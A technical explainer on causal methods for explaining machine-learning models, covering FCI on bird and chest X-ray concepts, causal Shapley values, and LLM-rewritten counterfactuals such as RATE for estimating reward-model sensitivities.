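The bird data become sparse because FCI can hold up to four attributes fixed at once. Four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, which leaves fewer than six images per combination on average. From those few images, the test has to detect whether a fifth attribute is related to an output with nine possible values.

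*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing in Practice* cites Shah and Peters's proof that no conditional independence test can be valid for every distribution in finite samples and still have useful power. The proof concerns continuous variables, so it does not apply directly to tests on attributes with a few values. The more immediate problem for those tests is that there are too few images with each combination of values.

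Merging the values causes the opposite error. Blue, yellow and red became a single category for attributes such as wing colour. If the network responds specifically to yellow wings, holding the merged category fixed still lets the colour vary. Other attributes that are correlated with yellow wings would then remain associated with the output, and FCI could report them as possible causes.

The bird data may also lack an attribute that could do what the circles did in the simulation. Because species influences nearly all the attributes and was left out of the graph, nearly all pairs of attributes would stay dependent with unlimited data, however many others the analyst held fixed. FCI would then have few missing edges from which to infer directions, and most attributes would be left undecided. Some of the bird graphs do contain definite arrows, probably because the tests missed weak associations.

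### The X-ray experiment

The second experiment used 239 chest X-rays, 120 with pneumonia and 119 without. For each image, the researchers recorded whether the radiology report mentioned any of seven findings. The network was 74.55% accurate on test images. Across 100 resamples, with a threshold of 0.05, the stable edges came from atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (a dense area in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. Masses and nodules did not appear to matter.

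The comparison images make this result less convincing. They came from X-rays whose reports listed "no findings", so any image with one of the seven findings was a pneumonia image. A network that recognised pneumonia somewhat better than chance would therefore give different outputs for images with and without effusion, even if it ignored the fluid and used some unlabelled sign. A finding common among the pneumonia patients would also be easier to detect in 239 images than a rare one.

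This is a selection effect rather than an ordinary hidden confounder. PAGs can represent selection with additional edge types, but the researchers left these out because they considered them irrelevant to their purposes.

The stability scores do not show whether the findings are causes either, because they count edges that mean "cause" together with undecided edges, which mean "cause or confounding or both". A finding with an undecided edge in all 100 resamples would have a stability of 100%, even though none of the graphs ruled out confounding. In the X-ray data, the edges from the three main findings were sometimes definite and sometimes undecided. Resampling shows how much the graph depends on the particular images in the sample, but an error caused by how the images were chosen would recur in every resample.

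The researchers had no reference effects for either experiment. They compared their graphs with the output of LIME and SHAP, two methods that highlight influential parts of an image, and concluded that the highlights could not separate concepts in the same place, such as wing shape and wing pattern. That is a fair criticism of the highlights, but it does not show that the graphs are correct. In early versions of the paper, the researchers called their assessment subjective and said they had no expertise in birds or lungs. They suggested a better test, which was to realistically edit an X-ray to show an effusion and see whether the output changed.

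### Weaker assumptions give weaker answers

The method allows hidden confounding between any two concepts, and between any concept and the output, so a confounder does not by itself make the graph wrong. With enough data, correct tests and faithfulness, FCI finds the right graph. But that graph may leave most questions unanswered. According to the early versions of the paper, the results can be only weakly informative if the data cannot rule out confounding anywhere.

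The lottery for a free cooking course is an example. Two-stage regression gave the correct effect of food on the score, 1, because the analyst knew that the course affected the score only through the food. Suppose FCI receives the lottery results, food labels and scores, but not that knowledge. The lottery is associated with food and with the score, and it remains associated with the score among reviews with good food, because winners can serve good food even if their restaurants are otherwise mediocre. FCI therefore keeps all three edges, so step 3 does not apply, and the result is again "food ○→ score".

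The analyst could add that the winners were drawn at random, which rules out a common cause of the lottery and the score. The association between them would then have to be causal, so the course does raise scores. It may not do so through the food, because the course might also have taught the waiters something. To rule that out, the analyst would have to know what the course taught.

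## Shapley values computed on a causal graph

The graphs that FCI produces contain no effect sizes. An analyst who assumes a complete causal graph, including where hidden confounders act, can calculate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, usually with the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

### Three ways to score a set of features

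Let v(S) be the average prediction when the analyst fixes only the features in the set S. Starting from the empty set, the analyst adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of feature i averages over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

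Here n is the number of features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values for all features add up to the prediction for this case minus the average prediction.

The formula does not specify how to fill in the features outside S. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, compare three rules using an invented company. Age influences education, both influence seniority, and education and seniority influence salary. Each variable is 0 or 1. Suppose the analyst fixes only education, at "has a degree". The probabilities in the example then give these scores:

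| Rule | Source of the values for age and seniority | Chance of a high salary |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All employees | 0.705 |
| Conditional | Employees who have a degree | 0.818 |
| Interventional | All employees, if everyone had been given a degree | 0.799 |

The marginal rule ignores the fact that a degree helps people reach senior posts. The conditional rule includes this, but it also gives the degree credit for the higher average age of employees who have one, and a degree cannot make anybody older. The interventional rule counts only what the degree changes:

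$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues use this rule to explain a model's predictions. Jung and colleagues (2022) proposed do-Shapley values, which follow the same rule and can also explain a real outcome, such as the salary itself.

### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose a model returns its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. The two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. In the case to be explained, both equal 1. Among all cases with x₁ = 1, the average of x₂ is 0.6.

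Setting x₁ to 1 raises the average of x₂ from 0 to 0.6 if x₁ causes x₂, but leaves it at 0 if a hidden variable causes both and neither affects the other.

| Features fixed at 1 | Score if x₁ causes x₂ | Score if a hidden variable causes both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders to average over. On the graph where x₁ causes x₂,

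$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.6-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.6) = 0.7$$

With the hidden common cause, the same calculation gives 0 and 1. Both graphs can generate the same data, so the data cannot show which pair of numbers is right. The example is a special case of a derivation by Heskes and colleagues, who also show that the conditional rule gives the same values for both graphs, here 0.3 and 0.7.

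The marginal rule gives 0 and 1 for both. This is the right answer for an analyst who, like Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, asks only about the model's inputs. Heskes and colleagues want explanations to include the effects features have on each other in the real world. Otherwise, root causes such as genetic markers that act through other features get no credit.

Marginal and causal Shapley values gave different explanations for a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. That temperature is low for October and high for December, but marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season and differed between the two days.

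Their method does not require a full graph. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and assumes for each group that the remaining dependence within it comes from either a hidden common cause or mutual influence. For the bike model, they assumed confounding among the seasonal variables and mutual influence among the weather variables. When all the features are in one group, assuming confounding gives the marginal values, and assuming mutual influence gives the conditional ones.

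Even when the graph is agreed, Shapley values depend on how the analyst defines a contribution. Asymmetric Shapley values use only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂, they assign 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂, instead of 0.3 and 0.7.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) proposes another measure, which counts only what a variable adds to what it inherits from its causes. If train A delays train B, which then delays train C, B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay excludes the part that came from A. In the two-feature example with x₁ as the cause, x₁ would account for 36% of the variance of the output and x₂ for 64%. The method assumes that all the variables' noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden confounders.

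### Which hidden confounders prevent an answer

If a graph has no hidden common causes, the graph and the data together determine every effect. Otherwise, whether they determine a given effect depends on where the hidden common causes are, as *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) explains. The ID algorithm, published by Shpitser and Pearl in 2006, uses the graph to decide whether an effect can be identified without assuming a form for the relationships between variables.

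Some hidden confounders do no harm. In the two-feature example, the attributions of 0 and 1 are identified once the analyst assumes that the features share a hidden cause and do not affect each other. An effect can also be identified when a feature has both a causal link and a hidden common cause with another variable. Suppose X affects B only through A, and a hidden variable influences X and B but not A. The analyst can then estimate the effect in two parts:

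$$P(b \mid do(x)) = \sum_a P(a \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(b \mid a, x')\,P(x')$$

The link from X to A has no confounder, and adjusting for X removes the confounding between A and B. If all relationships are linear and raising X by 1 raises A by 0.5, while raising A by 1 with X held fixed raises B by 2, then the effect of X on B is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

No such solution exists when a feature directly affects the outcome and shares a hidden cause with it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two models of a feature x and an outcome y. In both models, x = u, and the hidden cause u and the noise e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

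| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | y = x − u + e | y = e |
| Observed data | x and y unrelated | x and y unrelated |
| Average of y after setting x = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of x when x = 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Model 1, the hidden cause u exactly cancels the effect of x in the observed data. When the analyst sets x from outside, u no longer changes with x, and the effect appears. The exact cancellation keeps the example simple, but the problem does not depend on it.

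This situation is common for real outcomes. For example, genes may influence both body weight and diabetes, and weight may also affect diabetes. The situation cannot arise for the output of a model whose inputs are all recorded, but it can arise for the review scorer A + 2B when service has no label. For a review with good food, the correct Shapley value of food is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, since the average score is 1.5 and would be 2 if all the food were good. Using the observed averages would give 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1.

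However, causal Shapley values may not be identifiable even when all the inputs are recorded. In the example with f = x₂, suppose that x₁ affects x₂ and the two also share a hidden cause. If raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by a, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are a/2 and 1 − a/2. The data fit any value of a, because the hidden cause can account for the rest of the correlation. An effect of 0.2 gives attributions of 0.1 and 0.9, while an effect of −0.4 gives −0.2 and 1.2. The marginal rule avoids this problem because its attributions don't depend on the unidentified effect of x₁ on x₂.

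### One causal model for every set

With n features, there are 2ⁿ sets of features to score. Jung and colleagues derived a separate formula for each set and estimated its terms from data, which quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Parafita and colleagues fit a single causal model and used it for all the sets.

1. Draw the causal graph, including any hidden confounders, and check that the effects are identified.
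2. Train a model that generates each variable from its causes on the graph, random noise and any hidden confounders that affect it. The training aims to reproduce the joint distribution of the recorded data.
3. To score a set, generate many artificial cases in causal order, but keep the features in the set at their values in the case being explained.
4. Average the outcome over these cases, and enter the averages into the Shapley formula.

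The trained model may represent the hidden confounder quite differently from how it actually works. This does not matter for an identified effect, because every model with the correct graph and the correct distribution of recorded data gives the same answer. For an unidentified effect, the procedure would still produce a number, but it would depend on arbitrary details of the model.

Many sets also have the same score. If A affects the outcome only through B, fixing A makes no difference once B is fixed. Parafita and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds such redundancies and reuses the earlier score. In random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of being present, the algorithm avoided scoring nearly 90% of the sets as the graphs grew towards 20 features.

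They tested the method's accuracy on simulated data with five features, in 30 runs of 1,000 cases each. The outcome was the output of a trained model, and the reference attributions came from the true generating process. In one version, a hidden variable influenced features X and B, and X affected B through A, as in the two-part calculation above. The more closely a causal model reproduced the data, the more accurate its attributions were. Flexible neural networks did best and a linear model did worst, with or without the hidden variable. The marginal rule overstated the importance of two features and understated that of two others.

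The test confirms that the method can handle a hidden confounder in a known position. The researchers gave the fitted models the same graph that generated the data, so the results do not show what happens when the analyst omits the confounder from the graph or puts it in the wrong place.

In a larger run with 100 features, training took 16 seconds. Explaining one case with 1,000 random orders took 21 minutes and 14 seconds, compared with 26 minutes and 1 second without reusing scores. The average error was 0.00027, but both the simulated process and the fitted model were linear, which is an easy case.

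Parafita and colleagues also applied the method to a health survey, to explain diabetes itself rather than a model's prediction. They drew the graph "using common sense" and warned readers not to treat the medical conclusions as rigorous. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index ranked as the most important features. A body mass index above 30 raised the estimated chance of diabetes by up to 20 percentage points. If genes or diet affect both weight and diabetes in ways the survey does not record, these attributions may be confounded.

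When Shapley values are used to explain a real outcome, they also leave unexplained the difference between the individual's outcome and the average for people with the same features. Parafita and colleagues prove that the analyst can attribute this difference to noise if the noise simply adds to the outcome and no hidden variable links the outcome to a feature. In their analysis of bike rentals, noise was the second-largest contributor, after the hour of the day.

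### Checking first and computing exactly

In the 2025 method, the analyst could check each set of features during the calculation and had to stop if its effect was unidentified, possibly after hours of work. Witter and colleagues proved that the effect of every set is identified if the effect of each single feature is. With 20 features, 20 checks therefore replace more than a million, and the analyst can run them before training anything. If a check fails, the analyst needs stronger assumptions or an instrument.

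Witter and colleagues also showed how to compute the Shapley values exactly without scoring redundant sets. Their algorithm starts with all features fixed and finds those that can reach the outcome without passing through another fixed feature. Removing any one of these from the fixed set gives a set with a different pattern of open paths, and the algorithm repeats this step until it has found every pattern. It then scores one set per pattern and weights each score by how often the pattern occurs in the Shapley formula. If x₁ causes x₂ and the model returns x₂, three scores are enough: 0 with nothing fixed, 0.6 with only x₁ fixed, and 1 with x₂ fixed, whether or not x₁ is also fixed.

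The number of distinct patterns ranges from about n to 2ⁿ, depending on the graph. In 156 datasets from TALENT, a collection of tabular data, it was often well below 2ⁿ. For cases with still too many patterns, the researchers combined their search with two existing estimators, RegressionMSR and LeverageSHAP, which approximate Shapley values from a limited number of scores. The table gives the median relative squared error. The budget is the number of scores allowed, as a share of the distinct patterns.

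| Budget | RegressionMSR | With graph search | LeverageSHAP | With graph search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 75% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The graph search greatly improved RegressionMSR at every budget, but it somewhat increased LeverageSHAP's median error until the budget covered all the patterns. The paper's claim that the new estimators consistently outperform the old ones is therefore too strong.

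These errors measure the accuracy of the arithmetic. Nobody knows the true causal graphs of the 156 datasets, so Witter and colleagues learned graphs from the data, fitted a model to each, and treated the result as the truth. None of the learned graphs included a hidden confounder. One of their illustrations uses Brazilian housing data with floor area as the outcome. They kept only the features that the learned graph treats as causes of floor area, including the rent, the property tax and the cost of fire insurance. A home's size is much more likely to affect its rent and insurance cost than the reverse. The Shapley values are exact for the learned graph, but they are computed as if a higher insurance bill could increase a home's floor area.

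The identifiability check cannot detect such mistakes, because its only input is the graph. Both graphs in the two-feature example pass the check, but the exact algorithm would give x₁ an attribution of 0.3 on one and 0 on the other. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph, and Witter and colleagues leave quantifying that sensitivity to future work.

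## Changing the input with a language model

A causal graph lets an analyst calculate how changing one feature would affect the others. With text, the analyst can change one concept directly by having a language model rewrite the input. The analyst then runs the model being explained on both versions and subtracts one output from the other.

The review scorer A + 2B gives a score of 2 to a review with bad food and good service. If the rewrite praises the food and changes nothing else, it scores 3, so the estimated effect of good food is correctly 1. The analyst needs no label for service, because service is the same in both versions, as are the ambiance, the diner's vocabulary and anything else the rewrite leaves unchanged. These all have zero imbalance in the omitted variable formula, so they cause no bias even if nobody has thought of them.

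### Prompting for an edit

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, follow this strategy in four steps.

1. Draw a causal graph of the concepts and use it to find the confounders of the concept under study.
2. Prompt a language model to change the concept from one value to another while holding the confounders fixed.
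3. Leave the mediators free to change, and optionally tell the language model that the edit may affect them. To estimate only the direct effect, hold them fixed too.
4. Run f on the original and the edited text and subtract. Averaging over several edits of the same text makes the estimate more accurate.

Adjustment requires the analyst to label the confounders in every text, but here the analyst just names them in the prompt. A confounder missing from the prompt does not bias the estimate as long as the language model does not change it.

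The analyst still needs the causal graph to decide how to treat mediators. If noise makes a restaurant's service worse, a review rewritten to describe a noisy dining room should keep its praise for the waiters only if the analyst wants to measure the direct effect of noise. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which uses generated texts to reduce bias in language models, acknowledges that its results depend on the causal model behind those texts and that latent confounding may leave some bias in the estimated effects.

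Gat and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports such edits. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Methods that use only observed data can fail, because an unobserved confounder can reverse the true order without changing the explanation. However, the proof assumes that edited texts get the same average output as texts produced by a real intervention, and it gives no reason to think that a particular language model writes such texts.

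### Finding a match

Running a large language model for every explanation is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues developed a matching method that they report is up to 1,000 times faster. It searches a collection of existing texts for one that has the desired value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original.

They train a smaller model to represent texts as lists of numbers, so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Suppose a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the analyst wants to know the effect of good service. The training uses four types of text, listed here in the order the trained model should rank them, from most to least similar to the original review.

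| Type of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct edit | The same review with a friendly waiter |
| Valid match | Another review that praises the food, service and ambiance |
| Wrong edit | The same review with the rude waiter but without the decor |
| Invalid match | A complaint about bland food in a loud restaurant |

A large language model writes the edits used for training. After training, to explain an input, the analyst only has to find the most similar text with good service, or find the ten most similar and average their results.

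A match describes another diner's visit, so it can differ from the original in ways that nobody labelled. Suppose service has no label and the analyst wants the effect of good food on the scorer A + 2B. Among the reviews with bad food, 20% have good service. If 30% of their matches have good service, the estimated effect is 1 + 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.2. If the matches were drawn at random from the reviews with good food, 80% would have good service, and the estimate would again be 2.2. A good text representation can reduce this bias by capturing unlabelled concepts, but the analyst cannot check how well it captures them. Edits had lower errors than matches in tests by Gat and colleagues, but matching did best overall in tests by Toker and colleagues.

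### Edits that change too much

Edits have a similar weakness, because language models often change more than the prompt asks for. If an editor told to improve the food also improved the service in 10% of the reviews, the estimated effect of food would again be 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The bias follows the same formula, but the imbalance now comes from the editor instead of the restaurant. These extra changes are not hidden confounders in the strict sense, since the instruction to the editor causes the changes to both food and service.

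In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) show how large the problem can be for the reward models used to train chatbots. In one example, the language model GPT-4o lengthened an answer about video games that began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", without a capital letter. The longer version was also better written, and its reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, the reward fell only to 0.147. About four fifths of the apparent effect of length therefore probably came from the better writing.

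### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues turned this comparison into RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which discards the original's reward and compares the rewards of the two rewrites.

1. Label each answer y with W = 1 if it has the attribute under study, such as a positive tone, and W = 0 if it does not.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to the opposite value of W and "change *nothing* else".
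3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original value of W.
4. Subtract the reward of the rewrite without the attribute from the reward of the rewrite with it, and average over all answers.

If R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y in which the attribute has the value w, the estimate for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0 \end{cases}$$

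(The formula omits the user's prompt, which both rewrites share.) Averaging separately over the answers with W = 1 and W = 0 gives the effect within each group, and the two effects can differ substantially.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone and 1 point for having no typos, and the editor always fixes typos. The true effect of a positive tone is 2 points. The calculation for originals with typos is as follows.

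| Original | Reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with typos | 2 | Negative, no typos: 1 | Positive, no typos: 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Negative, with typos | 0 | Positive, no typos: 3 | Negative, no typos: 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

With equal numbers of both, even the single rewrites would average out to the correct 2, but not if typos and tone were related. Suppose half of the answers are positive and have no typos, and the other half are negative and have typos. The difference in average reward is then 3 − 0 = 3. A single rewrite gives 2 for the positive answers and 3 for the negative ones, or 2.5 on average, while two rewrites give the correct 2.

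Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased, with errors that shrink as 1/√n with the number of answers n, under two main assumptions:

- The off-target changes follow the same distribution in both directions. For example, the editor is as likely to fix typos when it makes a text positive as when it makes it negative.
- The reward is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on everything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and the other depends on whatever rewriting may change.

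In the proof, the second part of the reward has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels out of the difference. The researchers describe these conditions as only sufficient and use the theorem to show that imperfect rewrites give a correct causal estimate in at least some situations.

### Tests of RATE

For the main test, the researchers needed an attribute with no effect on the reward. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that do. One of these had typos in 30% of its words and a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, correcting the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 after a second rewrite. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2.0 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but 0 if the two rewrites are compared.

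Over the whole dataset, the estimates from single rewrites and from the comparison of averages became more negative as the share of misspelled words increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The test suits RATE well because GPT-4o corrects typos in almost any rewrite, whatever its direction.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and used review length as the attribute. They sampled about 9,000 film reviews, raising the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%. The estimate from comparing averages changed greatly as this share rose. The estimate from single rewrites was near zero and became more negative, while RATE's estimate did not change.

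The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model, using 5,148 answers in which helpfulness was increasingly correlated with complexity. The true effect was unknown, but it should not depend on how the researchers sampled the answers. The estimate from comparing averages rose with the correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and using two rewrites gave more stable estimates than using one.

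Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct biases in an earlier model, including its preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement was smaller than it seemed. The results show that the choice of method matters, but they cannot confirm RATE's figures because there are no reference effects for these models.

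The method is affordable. Writing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### When errors depend on the direction

The first assumption fails if the editor makes different off-target changes in the two directions. Suppose the reward model in the typo example also gives 0.5 points for exclamation marks, and the editor adds them when it makes a text positive and removes them when it makes a text negative. The positive rewrite then scores 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the negative one scores 1, so the estimate is 2.5 for every original, and further rewrites would repeat the error.

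This could happen in practice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can raise a reward model's score. In one of the sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues published, GPT-4o added "Certainly!" when it made an answer about a fish soup more positive and kept the word when it made the answer negative again, so the exclamation mark cancels out. In another, it turned a list of "unpopular choices" of vegetables into "unique and exciting options!", and only the positive version has an exclamation mark.

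Exclamation marks are arguably part of a positive tone, in which case 2.5 is the correct answer. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction to the editor partly defines the attribute, and recommend reading the rewrites and refining the instruction. Some texts have no clear value of the attribute to begin with. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to change the tone of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced "annoyingly the same size". The analyst can also count exclamation marks in both versions, but this works only for features the analyst thinks to check, and the method was supposed to make listing them unnecessary.

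The rewriting instructions can create a difference between the two directions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to compare reward models with human judges on 100 pairs of answers for each of five features. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for the human majority. The instruction for making an answer vague is to give a broad overview of many aspects, and the instruction for reversing this is to go into more depth on a single aspect, so the result measures vagueness and breadth together. The printed prompt for removing structure, such as lists, is an instruction to remove agreeable language. This may be a printing error, but if the researchers used that prompt, both answers in a pair could have kept their lists, and the reported preference for structure (89.5%) would reflect something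 else.

The formal version of the first assumption also requires that the off-target features after a rewrite do not depend on those before it. An editor that misses some typos violates this. Suppose each rewrite has a 50% chance of fixing all the typos in a text. Rewriting a positive original with typos as negative gives an average reward of 0.5. Rewriting the result as positive gives 2.75, because the editor has had two chances to fix the typos. The estimate is 2.25. For a negative original with typos, it is 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75. The errors cancel if typos are equally common in both groups. But if half of the originals are negative and only those have typos, the average is 1.875 instead of 2, because some of the original confounding remains after both rewrites.

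### Interactions with the tone

The second assumption fails if the effect of the attribute depends on something the editor changes. For example, typos might remove most of the benefit of a positive tone.

| | No typos | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 3 | 1 |
| Negative tone | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of a positive tone | 2 | 1 |

If half of the originals have typos, the true average effect is 1.5. An editor that fixes every typo produces only texts from the first column, so RATE gives 2 no matter how many texts the analyst uses. An estimate of 2 is correct for text without typos, and it may be more useful than the average for a reward model that will mostly score a chatbot's answers, which rarely contain typos. It would be misleading for a model that scores messages from the public.

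Interactions with features that the editor never changes are harmless. For example, a positive tone may have a larger positive effect in answers about holidays than in answers about illness, but this does no harm because both rewrites keep the topic.

### More precise edits

Researchers have also tried to prevent off-target changes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) first have a language model find the passages where two answers differ in the behaviour under study, and then edit those passages. Two language models rated the edits of 50 pairs of answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the ratings from one of them, GPT-5-mini.

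| Editing method | Adding the behaviour | Removing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Editing selected passages | 9.60 | 9.32 |

With a simple instruction, removing a behaviour was harder than adding it, which casts doubt on RATE's first assumption. Selecting the passages narrowed the gap from 1.41 points to 0.28. Part of this improvement may come from the procedure dropping cases in which the behaviour doesn't clearly distinguish the two answers. GPT-5-mini was also rating its own edits, although the second judge found a similar pattern. The ratings don't measure how much the remaining flaws affect the reward.

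He and colleagues test proposed explanations in both directions. An explanation passes only if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's reward. This offers some protection against an editor that always fixes typos. If the behaviour had no effect, fixing typos would raise the reward in both cases, so the explanation would fail. But if exclamation marks raise the reward, a behaviour with no effect could still pass when the editor adds exclamation marks along with the behaviour and removes them along with it.

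Even their successful examples include off-target changes. One edit was meant to make the answer "FM system" mention its source, but it also changed "system" to "systems", which fits the question better. The reward rose from −1.820 to −0.621, and we cannot tell from this edit alone how much of the increase came from the plural.

Tighter instructions may help with texts that state each concept separately. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) edits questions about social bias, in which most facts about a person have their own clause. Its prompt restricts the edit to the clauses that express the chosen concept and forbids new facts. It would be difficult to restrict an edit this way for tone, which can affect every sentence.

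Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use edited answers to train reward models, but acknowledge that other features may change along with the intended one. The clearer of two answers may also be longer, for instance. They therefore also train the reward model to score the same two answers as a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the longer one should not score higher. This makes the trained model less sensitive to unintended changes but doesn't measure how an existing model responds to them.

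### Comparison with a paraphrase

A model may also change its output after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9%, so the second figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. Matching the share matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. For one question about whether patients could manage at home, the proportion of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the proportion of text paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%. The researchers then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two language models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger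 change than the paraphrase produced, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

These results do not prove that gender had no effect. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect. The share of changed answers also doesn't show which way the answers changed. If paraphrasing changed answers at random while gender swaps always changed them towards the same treatment, the two shares could be equal even though the model was biased.

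For such cases, Yang and colleagues estimate a signed effect. They asked a language model to name the profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with swapping nothing, and swapping it to male had the opposite effect. Yet gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

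The signed estimate removes effects that are the same in both directions, just as the single-rewrite estimates of 1 and 3 average to 2 when typos are equally common in both groups. It does not remove the effects of off-target changes that depend on the direction, and a paraphrase would not reveal them either, since it has no direction. The risk is small for a gender swap that replaces only gendered words. It is larger for tone, because an editor can make a text more positive in many ways, and a reward model may respond differently to each.

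## Tests of explanation methods against known effects

Researchers can also use pairs of original and edited texts to measure how accurate other explanation methods are, taking the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts as the reference effect. Some have paid people to edit real texts, while others have built an artificial process that generates texts and run it twice to produce each pair.

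These tests compare an explanation with the explained model's behaviour, not with the real outcome, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does. In the CEBaB benchmark, for example, changing the service from bad to good raised the star rating that people gave a review by 0.98 on average, but it raised a BERT model's predicted rating by 1.42, which is the effect a correct explanation of that model would report.

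### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else unchanged. Each concept could be positive, negative or unknown, meaning the review did not mention it. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and in 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

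The researchers compared six explanation methods with a simple matching baseline. To estimate the effect of good service on a review, the baseline compares that review with a random one that has good service and the same labels for the other three concepts. For BERT, this baseline did best overall, and only nullspace projection and the S-Learner equalled or beat it on any of the three distance measures.

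The methods did not all have the same information. The baseline used predicted labels for all four concepts, whereas CausaLM and nullspace projection had no information about which change was being tested and could only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they handle confounding.

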